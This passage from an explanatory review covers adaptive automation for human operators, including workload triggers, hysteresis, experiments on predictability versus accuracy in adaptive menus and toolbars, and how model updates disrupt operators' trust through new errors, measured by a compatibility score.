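3. *Compare with a threshold.* The aid was due to come on when the share fell more than one standard deviation below the baseline, and to go off when it rose more than one standard deviation above.
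4. *Change the help.* At the end of the minute, the aid came on or went off without warning. (An experimenter secretly made the switch by pressing a space bar.)
5. *Measure again.* The aid affected how much attention the participant had left for the gauge, and so affected the next measurement.

If *m* is the latest score, *μ* the baseline and *σ* the standard deviation, the rule is

aid on if *m* < *μ* − *σ*; aid off if *m* > *μ* + *σ*; otherwise no change.

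The second step is the most doubtful, because nobody can observe mental load directly. A participant might miss the pointer because the aircraft are demanding, but might also find the gauge boring or unimportant.

### Events, performance, physiology and operator models

The simplest trigger is an event. US Air Force fighters have a system that takes over the flight controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The National Academies committee notes that the system has been credited with saving several lives but may make pilots complacent. Event triggers are probably the easiest for an operator to anticipate, because the operator can often see the event too. But designers have to foresee the events, and the trigger doesn't depend on whether the operator is coping.

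Performance triggers respond slowly, with a delay that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put at tens of seconds to many minutes. Adding an artificial gauge to a real control room would also be unwelcome, so de Greef and Arciszewski measured performance on the main task instead. In their naval system, the officer and the computer each classify every ship and aircraft on the display. The system treats a growing number of disagreements, together with slower reactions to them, as a sign that the officer is falling behind. However, some disagreements will arise because the computer is wrong.

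Physiological triggers use signals such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity, which are available continuously and require no extra task. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think these signals could trigger help rapidly, but they say nobody has reliably shown that the signals suit rugged field operations. De Greef and Arciszewski object that the body reacts only after the load has risen, so even these signals arrive late. An operator who shows physiological strain may also be performing well by trying harder.

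An operator model estimates the load from the situation, without measuring the person. The naval model uses the number of contacts on the display and how many of them are unknown, suspect or hostile. In a test with 18 students, workload ratings rose steadily across scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 contacts. In a test with eight Dutch naval officers and assistants, scenarios with more ambiguous contacts led to slower reactions and more contacts left waiting, but not to higher workload ratings. De Greef and Arciszewski think the naval staff kept the work comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk elsewhere. A trigger that relied on their ratings would have stayed off while the backlog grew. This is a good argument for hybrid triggers, which combine several measures.

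### Rapid switching near a threshold

Suppose an aid turns on when a load score rises above 70 and turns off when it falls below 70. Successive scores of 69, 71, 68 and 72 would switch it on, off and on again, although the work had hardly changed. Averaging several scores would remove most of this noise. But the aid could still keep switching on and off, because effective help lowers the score that triggered it.

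If the aid takes 15 points off the load, an operator at 72 drops to 57 when it comes on. The aid then goes off, the load returns to 72, and the aid comes on again. The usual remedy, which engineers call hysteresis, is to use a lower threshold for switching off than for switching on. A switch-off threshold of 60 would be too high here, since the aid brings the load down to 57. With a threshold of 50, the aid stays on until the unaided load falls below 65. In general, the gap between the thresholds must be larger than the effect of the aid.

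Designers can also limit how often the help changes. The NASA simulation could switch at most once a minute. A long minimum interval between changes makes the system steadier and easier to follow, but it also keeps help on after the need has passed, or off after the need has arisen.

The NASA study found a problem that neither remedy solves. One group's aid was a table listing each aircraft's speed, direction and risk of collision. Participants caught fewer pointer deviations with the table than without it, probably because they spent time studying it. The rule relied on the aid improving the gauge score, so once the table was on, the score was unlikely to rise far enough to switch it off. This group had significantly fewer switches than the group whose aid helped to carry out clearances, and a designer who looked only at the number of switches might have thought the loop was stable when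 it was stuck.

### Adaptive help against the same help left on

People with an adaptive aid may do better than people with no aid simply because they have an aid. A fair test of adaptation therefore also needs a group that has the same aid all the time.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe such a test, which Brian Hilburn and colleagues ran in 1997. Military air traffic controllers used a tool that worked out descent paths for arriving aircraft. They had the tool all the time, only in light traffic or only in heavy traffic. Pupil size and heart-rate variability indicated a lower workload when they had it only in heavy traffic. This is the clearest evidence here for adaptation itself, because workload was lower with less of the same help. One likely reason is that checking the computer's solution also takes effort, and in light traffic it may take more effort than solving the problem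 unaided. But the benefit was in workload, which does not guarantee better decisions.

The kind of help also matters. In a 2013 experiment, 60 undergraduates had to drive a simulated ground robot along a route while watching its video for armed people and reporting changes on a map. The map task alternated between easy and hard every six minutes. For 31 participants, the aid was a sound that announced each map change, and for the other 29 it was automatic driving. Everyone completed two 24-minute scenarios with the aid always on and two in which it switched on and off according to the difficulty of the map task.

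Judging by heart-rate variability, adaptation lowered workload for participants with the sound and raised it for those with automatic driving. The researchers suggested that the sound helped with the task whose difficulty was changing, while automatic driving helped with a different task, so switching it on and off only distracted participants. A simpler explanation for the higher workload is that participants with automatic driving had to drive by hand half the time. Both effects were small, and the workload questionnaire showed no matching difference.

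Adaptation had mixed effects on performance. Participants with the sound identified 59.7 percent of map changes when it was always on, but 50.3 percent when it was adaptive. For participants with automatic driving, the figures were 43.3 and 40.8 percent. Across both groups, however, participants detected more of the armed people with adaptive help, 75.3 percent compared with 71.3 percent.

The timing was unfavourable to adaptation. The researchers delayed every switch by three minutes to imitate a system that needs time to detect overload. Because the difficulty changed every six minutes, the aid was in the wrong state for 12 of the 24 minutes, off during hard periods or on during easy ones. The experiment therefore shows the harm slow adaptation can do, but a faster trigger might have done better.

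Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, reported much larger benefits. Sixteen young adults supervised a simulated drone and ground robot in five-minute missions, while answering radio messages and watching for icons that moved on a map. An automated aid could identify the drone's targets for them. In the fixed condition, the aid came on halfway through every mission, while in the adaptive condition it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements so far. The table gives the results, and its first two rows cover the second half of each mission.

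| | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive aid was significantly better than the fixed one for icon movements and workload, but not for the questions. However, participants did badly enough to trigger the adaptive aid in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, including all the harder ones, and it came on at the same point as in the fixed missions. The results were the same when Parasuraman and colleagues excluded the participants who had not triggered it. The two treatments they compared were then almost identical, so better-timed help cannot explain the difference. It may be due to chance, or to something else that differed between the conditions. The advantage of either aid over no aid is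 much more convincing.

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) compared three groups of people remotely controlling robot arms: one with no assistance, one with fixed assistance based on the geometry of the task, and one with assistance that adapted to signs of the operator's emotional state. In the first task, the adaptive group had fewer negative feelings than the fixed group, but the unassisted group had the fewest. The unassisted group also reported less mental and physical workload than either assisted group. The paper suggests that when operators are unaware of shifts in control, an active assistant can cause friction until they get used to it.

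### Adaptive help against no help

The NASA study had no group with a constant aid. Its 40 participants were in five groups of eight. One group worked without help, and the other four each had an adaptive aid for a different stage of the work. One aid moved the viewing window to find aircraft, another provided the table of aircraft properties, a third listed aircraft in order of priority, and the last issued a clearance automatically once the participant had made contact. Each participant completed two 20-minute trials.

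The automatic clearances gave the best results. In the second trial, the group that had them cleared more aircraft, even during its manual minutes, than the group that never had help. Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt more easily to changes in help with finding and acting than to changes in help with analysis and decisions. The comparison is not entirely even, because the groups with help in finding and acting saw five aircraft at a time and the other two adaptive groups saw six. The researchers chose these numbers to make the workload similar, and overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including the one without help.

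If the conclusion is right, operators may find it relatively hard to get used to changes in a filter that ranks alarms, because such a filter is more like the priority list than the automatic clearance.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied separately how much the automation helped and how long it ran. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level ran for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the task, and they compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control. The level of automation mainly determined situation awareness and performance on the main task. The time spent under automation mainly determined perceived workload and performance on a second monitoring task, and both improved as that time increased. The low level gave the best performance, while intermediate levels gave better situation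 awareness without improving performance or reducing workload, so designers can't expect one setting to improve everything. But automation alternated with manual control on a fixed cycle, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of responding to an operator's needs. Full automation also provided a different kind of help from the low and intermediate levels, so it is a poor substitute for a condition in which the same help stays on throughout.

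Other researchers have tried to intervene before the operator becomes overloaded. In *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2017) triggered automated help when participants made bad decisions, defined as instructions that increased the number of aircraft pairs on course for a conflict. Depending on the condition, help began after one, two or three such decisions and lasted 30 seconds. During that time the system proposed heading changes and carried them out unless the participant rejected them within 15 seconds.

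Eighteen students and staff with some experience of air traffic control tried all three triggers and fully manual control. With the strictest trigger, the median number of urgent conflict alerts was zero, compared with two in every other condition. Workload did not differ significantly, but frustration contributed more to it under the strictest trigger. Participants complained that the advice interfered with their plans, which sometimes extended two or three instructions ahead. The system could detect a bad decision, but it could not tell when an instruction was the first step of a good plan. This was a less familiar failure of mutual predictability, in which the machine could not anticipate the person.

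Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested gaze-triggered help in *Eyes on the Mission*. Twenty-five students, most with military training, commanded a simulated convoy from a room of large displays. If an eye tracker detected that they had not noticed a critical change within three seconds, the main display showed a message, a change of colour or a flashing box. The comparison condition had no such cues.

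Participants scored higher with the cues overall, but the difference depended on the order of the missions. Those who started without cues did much better in their second mission, while those who started with cues did about equally well in both. The cues may still have helped both groups. If the cues and the practice from one mission each add about the same number of points, the first group gains both in its second mission, while the second group gains the practice but loses the cues, so its score barely changes. Jei and colleagues also report that 88 percent of participants did not notice the cues. This helps avoid distraction, but people who do not know they are getting help cannot notice when it is missing.

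The naval system produced a similar result with experienced users. The eight officers and assistants performed clearly better in its adaptive mode than in a non-adaptive mode, and their ratings of workload and trust did not differ between the modes. Whether adaptation caused the improvement depends on how much help the non-adaptive mode gave.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.50 standard deviations and improved task performance by about 0.35. Triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits. But the analysis combined comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual control, and it counted systems as adaptive even when the operator did the switching. The averages therefore suggest that flexible help is useful in general, but they do not show how much of the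 benefit comes from the system adapting itself.

### When a fixed model goes out of date

Even an operator with a perfectly steady workload could need a system that changes. Dataset shift is a difference between the data that engineers used to build a model and the data that the model receives in use. If *x* is the input and *y* the correct answer,

*P*_training(*x*, *y*) ≠ *P*_use(*x*, *y*).

Suppose engineers train a filter on a year of alarms from the oil platform and then freeze it. The filter has learned to hide alarms about the liquid level in one tank if they clear within ten seconds, because these were nearly always harmless. A few years later, the ageing wells produce more water, and the flow into the tank is less steady. The brief alarms are now more common, and more of them are early signs of a real problem. The figures in the table are invented.

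| | Brief alarms hidden in a year | Share that are important | Important alarms hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Later, if only the number had changed | 3,000 | 0.5% | 15 |
| Later, with both changes | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

The filter's rule has not changed, so an operator who knows it can still predict which alarms will disappear. But the filter now hides an important alarm of this kind more than once a week, up from about once every ten weeks. An operator who learned in the first year that these alarms were safe to ignore now has a dangerously outdated mental model. The main list doesn't show the change, because all the errors are among the hidden alarms. Average accuracy would hardly show it either, because the filter is still correct for about 98 percent of the brief alarms it hides, down from 99.5 percent.

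Freezing a system therefore keeps its outputs predictable for a given input, but not its errors. The operator's knowledge of those errors depends on the plant as well as the filter, and nobody can stop the plant from changing.

Engineers have long used adaptation to deal with slow changes like this. De Greef and Arciszewski describe an aircraft that becomes lighter as it burns fuel. An adaptive controller gradually reduces the fuel supply to keep the same speed, whereas a controller with settings fixed for the take-off weight would supply too much. This adaptation is easy to supervise because the cause is known and the change is gradual and always in the same direction. The ageing platform is harder to supervise because operators seldom respond to alarms that the filter hides. Engineers could retrain the filter on a random sample of those alarms, though this might also upset operators' expectations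 about other alarms.

An adaptive system can go out of date in the same way if its thresholds are fixed. In the NASA study, participants monitored the gauge less well in the second trial than in the first, so the aid was on for longer. Yet they cleared more aircraft, at least while the aid was on. Kaber and colleagues suggest that the participants were tired or had shifted their attention from the gauge to the aircraft. If their attention had shifted, the baseline from practice was out of date, and the system was treating a change of priorities as overload. Measuring a new baseline before each trial might have corrected this, but the same gauge score could then have switched the aid on in one trial and left it off in the next.

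## Experiments that set predictability against accuracy

Retraining an outdated filter should make it more accurate, but may leave the operator less able to predict what it will show. Designers of office software face a similar trade-off when they choose which commands to make easiest to reach. A simple rule, such as showing the most recently used commands, is easy to understand but often leaves out the command the user needs next. A machine-learning model may include that command more often, but users could not work out why it chose the commands it shows. Interface researchers have studied this trade-off with menus and toolbars, where they can count every wrong suggestion.

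### An adaptive toolbar with controlled accuracy

Two real algorithms usually differ in both predictability and accuracy, so comparing them reveals little about either property. Researchers can avoid this by simulating the algorithm. They decide beforehand which commands participants will have to find, then make the adaptive display contain the right one in a chosen share of cases.

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, used this method to vary the two properties separately. They defined accuracy as the percentage of the time the adaptive area contained the button the user needed. They called an algorithm predictable if users could easily model its strategy in their heads. Under these definitions, a toolbar can be perfectly predictable and still lack the right button half the time, as long as the user knows when it will be missing.

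Twenty-three experienced users of office software worked with a modified version of Microsoft Word. The screen showed them a picture of a button, and they had to find that button and click it. Every target button was inside a pop-up menu, and sometimes a copy was also on an adaptive toolbar of eight buttons at the top right. The researchers put this toolbar far enough from the ordinary buttons that participants had to look over at it deliberately. At most one of its buttons changed after each click.

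In the predictable conditions, the toolbar contained the eight most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable conditions, its contents changed at random to imitate the worst case, an algorithm that nobody can follow. The researchers fixed the order of the targets and the contents of the random toolbar so that both types of toolbar contained the right button either 50 or 70 percent of the time, depending on the condition. Every participant completed 60 clicks in each of the four conditions, and the analysis left out the first ten. The ratings in the table are averages on a seven-point scale.

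| | Random, 50% accurate | Recent, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Recent, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 196 s | 199 s | 176 s | 177 s |
| Toolbar used when it had the right button | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| Knew when the toolbar would help | 1.95 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 4.24 |
| Felt in control | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |
| Found the toolbar frustrating | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |

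Higher accuracy saved participants about 20 seconds, or a tenth of the time, and led them to use the toolbar more often when it could help. Predictability had no significant effect on either measure. Both properties made participants feel more in control. Accuracy also made the toolbar seem more useful, more efficient and less frustrating, while predictability gave participants a better sense of when the toolbar would contain what they needed.

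Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use. They directly compared the predictable toolbar at 50 percent accuracy with the random one at 70 percent. Participants were faster with the random toolbar, used it more, and rated it more useful and less frustrating. The researchers concluded that machine learning deserved further consideration in adaptive interfaces, but that gains in either accuracy or predictability could not fully make up for losses in the other.

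Most of the speed advantage probably came from participants avoiding more menus. The toolbar had the right button for 25 of the 50 timed clicks at the lower accuracy and for 35 at the higher. Given how often participants used it, they must have clicked about 18 and 30 toolbar buttons respectively. Those 12 extra uses would account for the 20 seconds if each saved a little over a second and a half. Predictability could save time only by telling participants where to look first. In a small eye-tracking follow-up, participants checked the toolbar in vain 41 percent of the time when it was random and 34 percent when it was predictable. They seemed to use the rule, but a wasted glance took very little time.

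The comparison also depends on how large each change was, because a 20-point change in accuracy and a switch from random to recent buttons can't be measured on a common scale. A rise in accuracy from 50 to 55 percent might have made no noticeable difference. But random behaviour is about as unpredictable as a toolbar can get, so it is still striking that predictability had no effect on speed.

### Menus that rearranged themselves

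Four years earlier, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) had judged adaptation less favourably. They had 27 students use split menus, which have a short section at the top for the most useful items. In the static version, this section always contained the four items that participants would need most often. In the adaptive version, the computer chose the four items based on how often and how recently participants had used them, and could change them after every selection. In the adaptable version, participants filled the section themselves.

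Participants made the same 200 selections twice with each type of menu, following a sequence from an office assistant's real work. The second run took an average of 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The static menu was significantly faster than the adaptive menu regardless of which one participants tried first. The adaptable menu was also faster than the adaptive one, except among participants who tried the adaptable menu first, several of whom never customised it properly. Fifteen participants liked the adaptable menu best, eight the adaptive and four the static.

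This experiment did not isolate predictability. Findlater and McGrenere tried to make the adaptive rule as predictable as possible, and they did not match its accuracy to the static menu's. The static menu also benefited from advance knowledge of the whole task, which a real designer would not have.

These times exclude the average of 142 seconds that participants spent customising the adaptable menu. After allowing for the improvement that practice alone produced with the static menu, customisation saved about 71 seconds per 200 selections. Recovering the time spent customising would therefore have taken about 400 selections, or roughly eight weeks of the office assistant's work.

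Spoken instructions may reduce this drawback. In *Say It or Grab It?*, Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026) studied mixed reality, in which virtual panels appear in the user's physical surroundings. Their 24 participants could tell panels how to behave, for example to follow them around the room, or adjust them by hand. Participants rated having both methods highest. They valued manual control partly because its results were certain. They often revised spoken instructions after seeing the effect, so a person who requests a change may still not foresee its result.

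### Moving familiar items or adding copies

The menu and toolbar results conflict much less when we consider how each design treated familiar items. The adaptive menu moved promoted items out of their usual places, which shifted other items. The toolbar only displayed copies, so participants who ignored it could still find every button in its usual place. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, call the first kind of adaptation mandatory and the second elective.

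Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006), in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, directly compared moving buttons with copying them. The moving version took buttons out of pop-up menus and put them on the main toolbar, which pushed other buttons aside. The copying version left the originals in place and put duplicates on a separate toolbar. Moving should have saved more effort, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach.

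In the first experiment, 26 people edited documents and preferred the copying version. In the second, eight researchers searched for specified buttons while the adaptive versions were either 30 or 70 percent accurate. Both adaptive versions were faster at the higher accuracy. Overall, the copying version was significantly faster than an ordinary interface, while the moving version's advantage over the ordinary interface fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.073). The two adaptive versions did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with eight participants. When a copied button was available, participants used it 93 percent of the time at the higher accuracy and 81 percent at the lower.

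How often the display changes also matters. In 1994, Sears and Shneiderman found that split menus helped people even though items moved, but their menus changed only once per session or once per user. Gajos and colleagues suggested that these infrequent changes explained why Sears and Shneiderman's results conflicted with Findlater and McGrenere's.

| Experiment | What happened to familiar items | How often the display could change | Speed compared with a fixed display |
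|---|---|---|---|
| Sears and Shneiderman, 1994 | Moved | Once per session or per user | Faster |
| Findlater and McGrenere, 2004 | Moved | After every selection | Slower |
| Gajos and colleagues, 2006, moving version | Moved | After every selection | Not significantly different |
| Gajos and colleagues, 2006, copying version | Stayed, with copies elsewhere | After every selection | Faster |

The fixed displays in these experiments varied in quality, so the table shows a pattern rather than a controlled comparison. In particular, Findlater and McGrenere's fixed menu was already an ideal split menu.

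Gajos and colleagues suspected that frequent changes made a display less predictable. Findlater and Gajos later pointed out that how often a display changes doesn't always determine how predictable it is. A rule based on recent use is easy to understand, yet it may change the display after every click. A user who can state the rule correctly can still reach for the wrong place if they don't remember the current layout.

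An alarm system can move an alarm from the main list to another screen, or copy the most urgent alarms to a separate panel and leave the full list unchanged. Copying is safer only if the operator still has time to read the full list. In a flood of 400 alarms, an operator may read only the panel and miss the other alarms. Highlighting alarms in the main list avoids the second panel. *A Framework for Adapting In-Car Touchscreen Interfaces to Driver Behaviors* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach, favoured by designers of car interfaces, in which important controls stand out when the driver is busy but stay in the same positions.

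### The effect of wrong suggestions on correct ones

Highlighting leaves every item in place, but it helps only if users are willing to rely on it. In *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, Tsandilas and schraefel (2005) asked 12 people to find country names in randomly ordered lists of 50. The computer highlighted four or eight names, and these included the right one in 60, 80 or 100 percent of searches. Five searches took an average of 29.1 seconds at 60 percent accuracy, 21.3 at 80 percent and 11.7 at 100 percent.

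Much of this difference came from searches in which the highlighting was wrong. But participants were also slower to find correctly highlighted names when the system was less accurate overall. Sometimes they overlooked the highlighted name and realised this only after searching the whole list. Participants took more than eight seconds to find a correctly highlighted name 78 times at 60 percent accuracy, 36 times at 80 percent and never at 100 percent. Nine of the 12 participants thought the least accurate system was wrong more than half the time.

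A second version also shrank the names that were not highlighted. Participants were slightly faster with it when the highlighting was always right, because the mouse had a shorter distance to travel, but this advantage disappeared as accuracy fell. At the two lower accuracy levels, they made 105 errors with the shrunken names and 42 with names of normal size. Shrinking is a mild form of suppression, since the other names remain visible but are harder to reach. It helped only when the highlighting was always right, and alarm filters cannot be guaranteed to be that accurate.

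Findlater and Gajos note that when the system in this study was wrong, it highlighted random names, so the less accurate versions may also have seemed less predictable. Some of the apparent effect of accuracy could therefore be due to predictability.

### Tests of perceived and actual predictability

Gajos and Chauncey (2017), in *The influence of personality traits and cognitive load*, later tested adaptive interfaces under heavier mental load and found that a second task reduced people's use of copied items by less than two percentage points. This suggests that busy people can still benefit from the copied items, though a laboratory task is much less demanding than a plant emergency.

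*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) varied the accuracy of timing instead. The system used skin conductance and mouse movements to estimate when people needed help with survey questions. Thirty-two participants received explanations from a language model at times that matched the estimates, went against them or were random. Well-timed help raised the share of correct answers from 41 to 62 percent, and participants rated it as more dependable. As with the random toolbar, people seemed willing to accept help whose logic they could not easily follow, as long as it was useful. But the researchers did not test whether participants could predict when help would come.

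How predictable people find a system is a poor measure of how well they can predict it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed 200 people how a computer classified the mood of short sentences, then asked them to predict its answers for new ones. Some participants saw a version with added randomness. They made significantly fewer correct predictions but did not rate the system as less predictable. Participants who trusted the system more also tended to predict it less well.

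In the toolbar experiment, by contrast, 11 of the 23 participants remarked without prompting that the random toolbar was confusing or unpredictable. They had seen with each click whether it contained the right button. Participants in the later study made predictions about new sentences, and Schuff and colleagues suspect that these participants relied on their own reading of the mood. An operator who knows the plant well could make a similar mistake by assuming that the filter hides whatever they would have hidden.

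The problem is more acute when an AI generates interfaces as needed, because users may have no familiar layout to return to. Research on these interfaces has only begun to address predictability. *AlignUI* (2026) asked people which generated controls they preferred for getting results with "no surprises", which measures preference rather than the ability to predict those results. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) scored usability and learnability but not predictability. Unlike the toolbar experiment, neither study varied accuracy and predictability independently.

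### When accuracy can compensate for unpredictability

Participants in the toolbar experiment could not overlook an error, because a picture showed them which button to find. If the toolbar lacked it, they opened a menu and lost a few seconds. They also learned how reliable the toolbar was, estimating its accuracy on average at 50 percent in the less accurate conditions and 69 percent in the more accurate ones. But nobody tells a platform operator which alarm to look for. If the filter wrongly hides one, the list shows no gap, so the operator may not correct the error or learn that the filter makes such errors.

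A defender of the more accurate filter can reply that it needs correcting less often. This is a good argument, but it leaves out how many of the remaining errors the operator catches. If a filter wrongly hides *e* important alarms a year, and the operator finds a share *d* of them in time, the number missed is

*e* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a predictable filter hides ten important alarms a year. The operators know which alarms it tends to hide, so they find eight and miss two. A more accurate and less predictable filter hides only five, but because the operators no longer know where to look, they find two and miss three. They would have to find at least three of the five to miss no more than they did before.

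If *d* is the same for both filters, operators miss fewer alarms with the more accurate one, unless they catch every error and so miss none with either. Participants in the toolbar experiment corrected every error, so higher accuracy only saved them time. Control-room operators who never looked at the hidden alarms would catch none of either filter's errors, so they would miss fewer alarms with the more accurate filter. Higher accuracy can fail to make up for lower predictability only when operators' knowledge of the filter helps them catch its mistakes, as in the earlier example of targeted checks. Researchers have found similar reversals with updated AI models, where a more accurate model made the person and the model perform worse together.

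The formula also gives all alarms equal weight. Halving the number of errors is no improvement if the remaining errors include the alarm for a valve that failed to close. In the toolbar experiment, every missing button mattered about equally, so a simple percentage was a fair measure of accuracy. Designers of an alarm filter would have to weight each error by the harm it could cause, and the most serious errors may be too rare for them to estimate the weighted total with any confidence.

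High accuracy can also reduce *d* by narrowing people's attention. Findlater and Gajos describe experiments in which accurate adaptive menus made people faster but less aware of the items they had not used. In a follow-up, high accuracy also harmed performance on new tasks. Similarly, an operator who has worked for months with an excellent filter may know little about the alarms it normally hides, which may first matter in an emergency.

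A driving-simulator study gives some support to this concern. In *Benefits and costs of adaptive user interfaces*, Lavie and Meyer tested four levels of adaptation in familiar and unfamiliar situations. According to Hwang and colleagues, who cite this study, fully adaptive interfaces can increase workload and impair performance in unfamiliar situations. Averaging performance over mostly routine work could easily hide this loss.

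The toolbar experiment was also too short to show how people's habits change. Each condition lasted two and a half to five minutes, but the reluctance to adapt that Klein and colleagues predict would probably take weeks of shifts to develop. A better test for alarm work would keep the four combinations of accuracy and predictability but give experienced operators several weeks with each. Researchers would not tell the operators which alarms to look for, and would count the important ones they missed.

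## What a model update does to the operator's expectations

An operator may keep checking the wrong alarms after a filter changes, as in the earlier example of targeted checks. The operator and filter together can then do worse than before, even if the filter makes fewer errors. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) was the first full treatment of this problem.

### Learning when to accept advice

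Bansal and colleagues studied people who repeatedly receive a model's recommendation on a case, either accept it or decide independently, and then learn from the outcome whether their decision was right. After enough cases, they have a mental model of when the advice is safe to accept.

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, an account of the research for general readers, gives the example of a doctor whose diagnostic model is 95 percent accurate and has been most helpful with older patients. An update raises the accuracy to 98 percent but introduces new mistakes on older patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes and, after a year of good results, has a sensible reason to keep accepting the model's advice.

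People can learn a model's errors only if the errors follow a pattern they can see. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned the pattern more easily when it involved fewer features and had no random element. A platform operator would probably struggle to learn a pattern that depends on six sensor readings.

### A game with an AI called Marvin

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the study, describes the team's main experiment. Online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin, which labelled each object "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept the label or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

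Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a worker who accepted every label would earn nothing on average:

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0.

To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong. Its errors followed a rule about visible features, such as "blue and square". The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects unaided and could improve only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

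Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For one group of workers, the error rule stayed the same. For another, the rule narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors. For the third, Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously labelled correctly.

Updates without new errors improved the team's results. When the update introduced new errors, results fell, then recovered and levelled off as workers learned the new rule. These workers did worse than they would have if Marvin had stayed at 80 percent.

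The payments help explain this. Suppose a worker has learned the old rule perfectly, and all the new errors are on objects that the worker trusts Marvin to label. The worker accepts Marvin's label for 80 of every 100 objects. Before the update, all 80 labels are correct and the worker earns $3.20. Afterwards, 65 are correct and 15 are wrong, so the worker earns $2.60 and loses $2.40, which leaves 20 cents. Once the worker has learned the new rule, they earn $3.40 per 100 objects.

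Compared with using the old Marvin, the worker therefore loses 3 cents on each object handled with the old habits and gains only a fifth of a cent on each one after relearning. With 75 rounds left, the update pays off only if the worker abandons the old habits within about four objects. The experiment's result thus depends on the heavy penalty for errors and on how soon the game ended. In a much longer game, the worker could have earned more with the more accurate Marvin.

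Workers also saw the result of every decision at once. Platform operators often don't, so they might recover more slowly or not at all.

### The cost of old habits

The same effect appears in a simpler example, with invented figures and no payments. The old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. The operator knows which 80, accepts the model's answers on those, and solves the other 20 alone with 75 percent accuracy. The new model is right on 90 cases, but these include only 72 of the original 80.

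| | Right among accepted answers | Right among cases solved alone | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 95 |
| New model, old habits | 72 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 87 |
| New model, new error pattern learned | 90 of 90 | 7.5 of 10 | 97.5 |

The new model corrects 18 of the old model's 20 errors, but the operator gets no benefit from this at first because they still solve those cases alone. The team would have dropped to 87 even if the new model had corrected all 20. The size of the initial fall depends only on how many cases the new model gets wrong that the old model got right.

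If the new model had been right on all of the original 80 cases and ten others, the team would have stayed at 95 while the operator kept the old habits and risen to 97.5 once the operator learned the new pattern. The eventual gain is the same, but the team's performance doesn't drop first.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure this property with a compatibility score, *C*:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) · *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) ÷ Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)).

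Here *x* is a case, *h*₁(*x*) is the old model's recommendation and *h*₂(*x*) is the new model's. *A* is 1 if the recommendation is right for that case and 0 if wrong, and Σ means adding up over all test cases. The score is therefore the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In the example it is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90.

That is what chance would produce. A model that is right on 90 percent of all cases will be right on about 90 percent of any 80 of them, unless its errors are related to the old model's. Retraining can therefore disrupt an operator's habits even when the new model has no unusual fault.

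Later researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong, which equals 1 − *C*.

Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible a new model is with the old one after ordinary retraining. They trained the old model on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would fail to repay, or a patient would die in hospital. They used two types of model and averaged the results over 500 runs. Performance in the table is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

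| Task | Logistic regression: performance | Compatibility | Neural network: performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new model was better than the one it replaced, but compatibility never exceeded 0.76. The new logistic regression model for hospital deaths was wrong on 60 percent of the cases the old model had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these scores may exaggerate the disruption a routine update causes.

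### Training a model to avoid new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of the previous model. For a yes-or-no question, it usually minimises the logarithmic loss, *L*:

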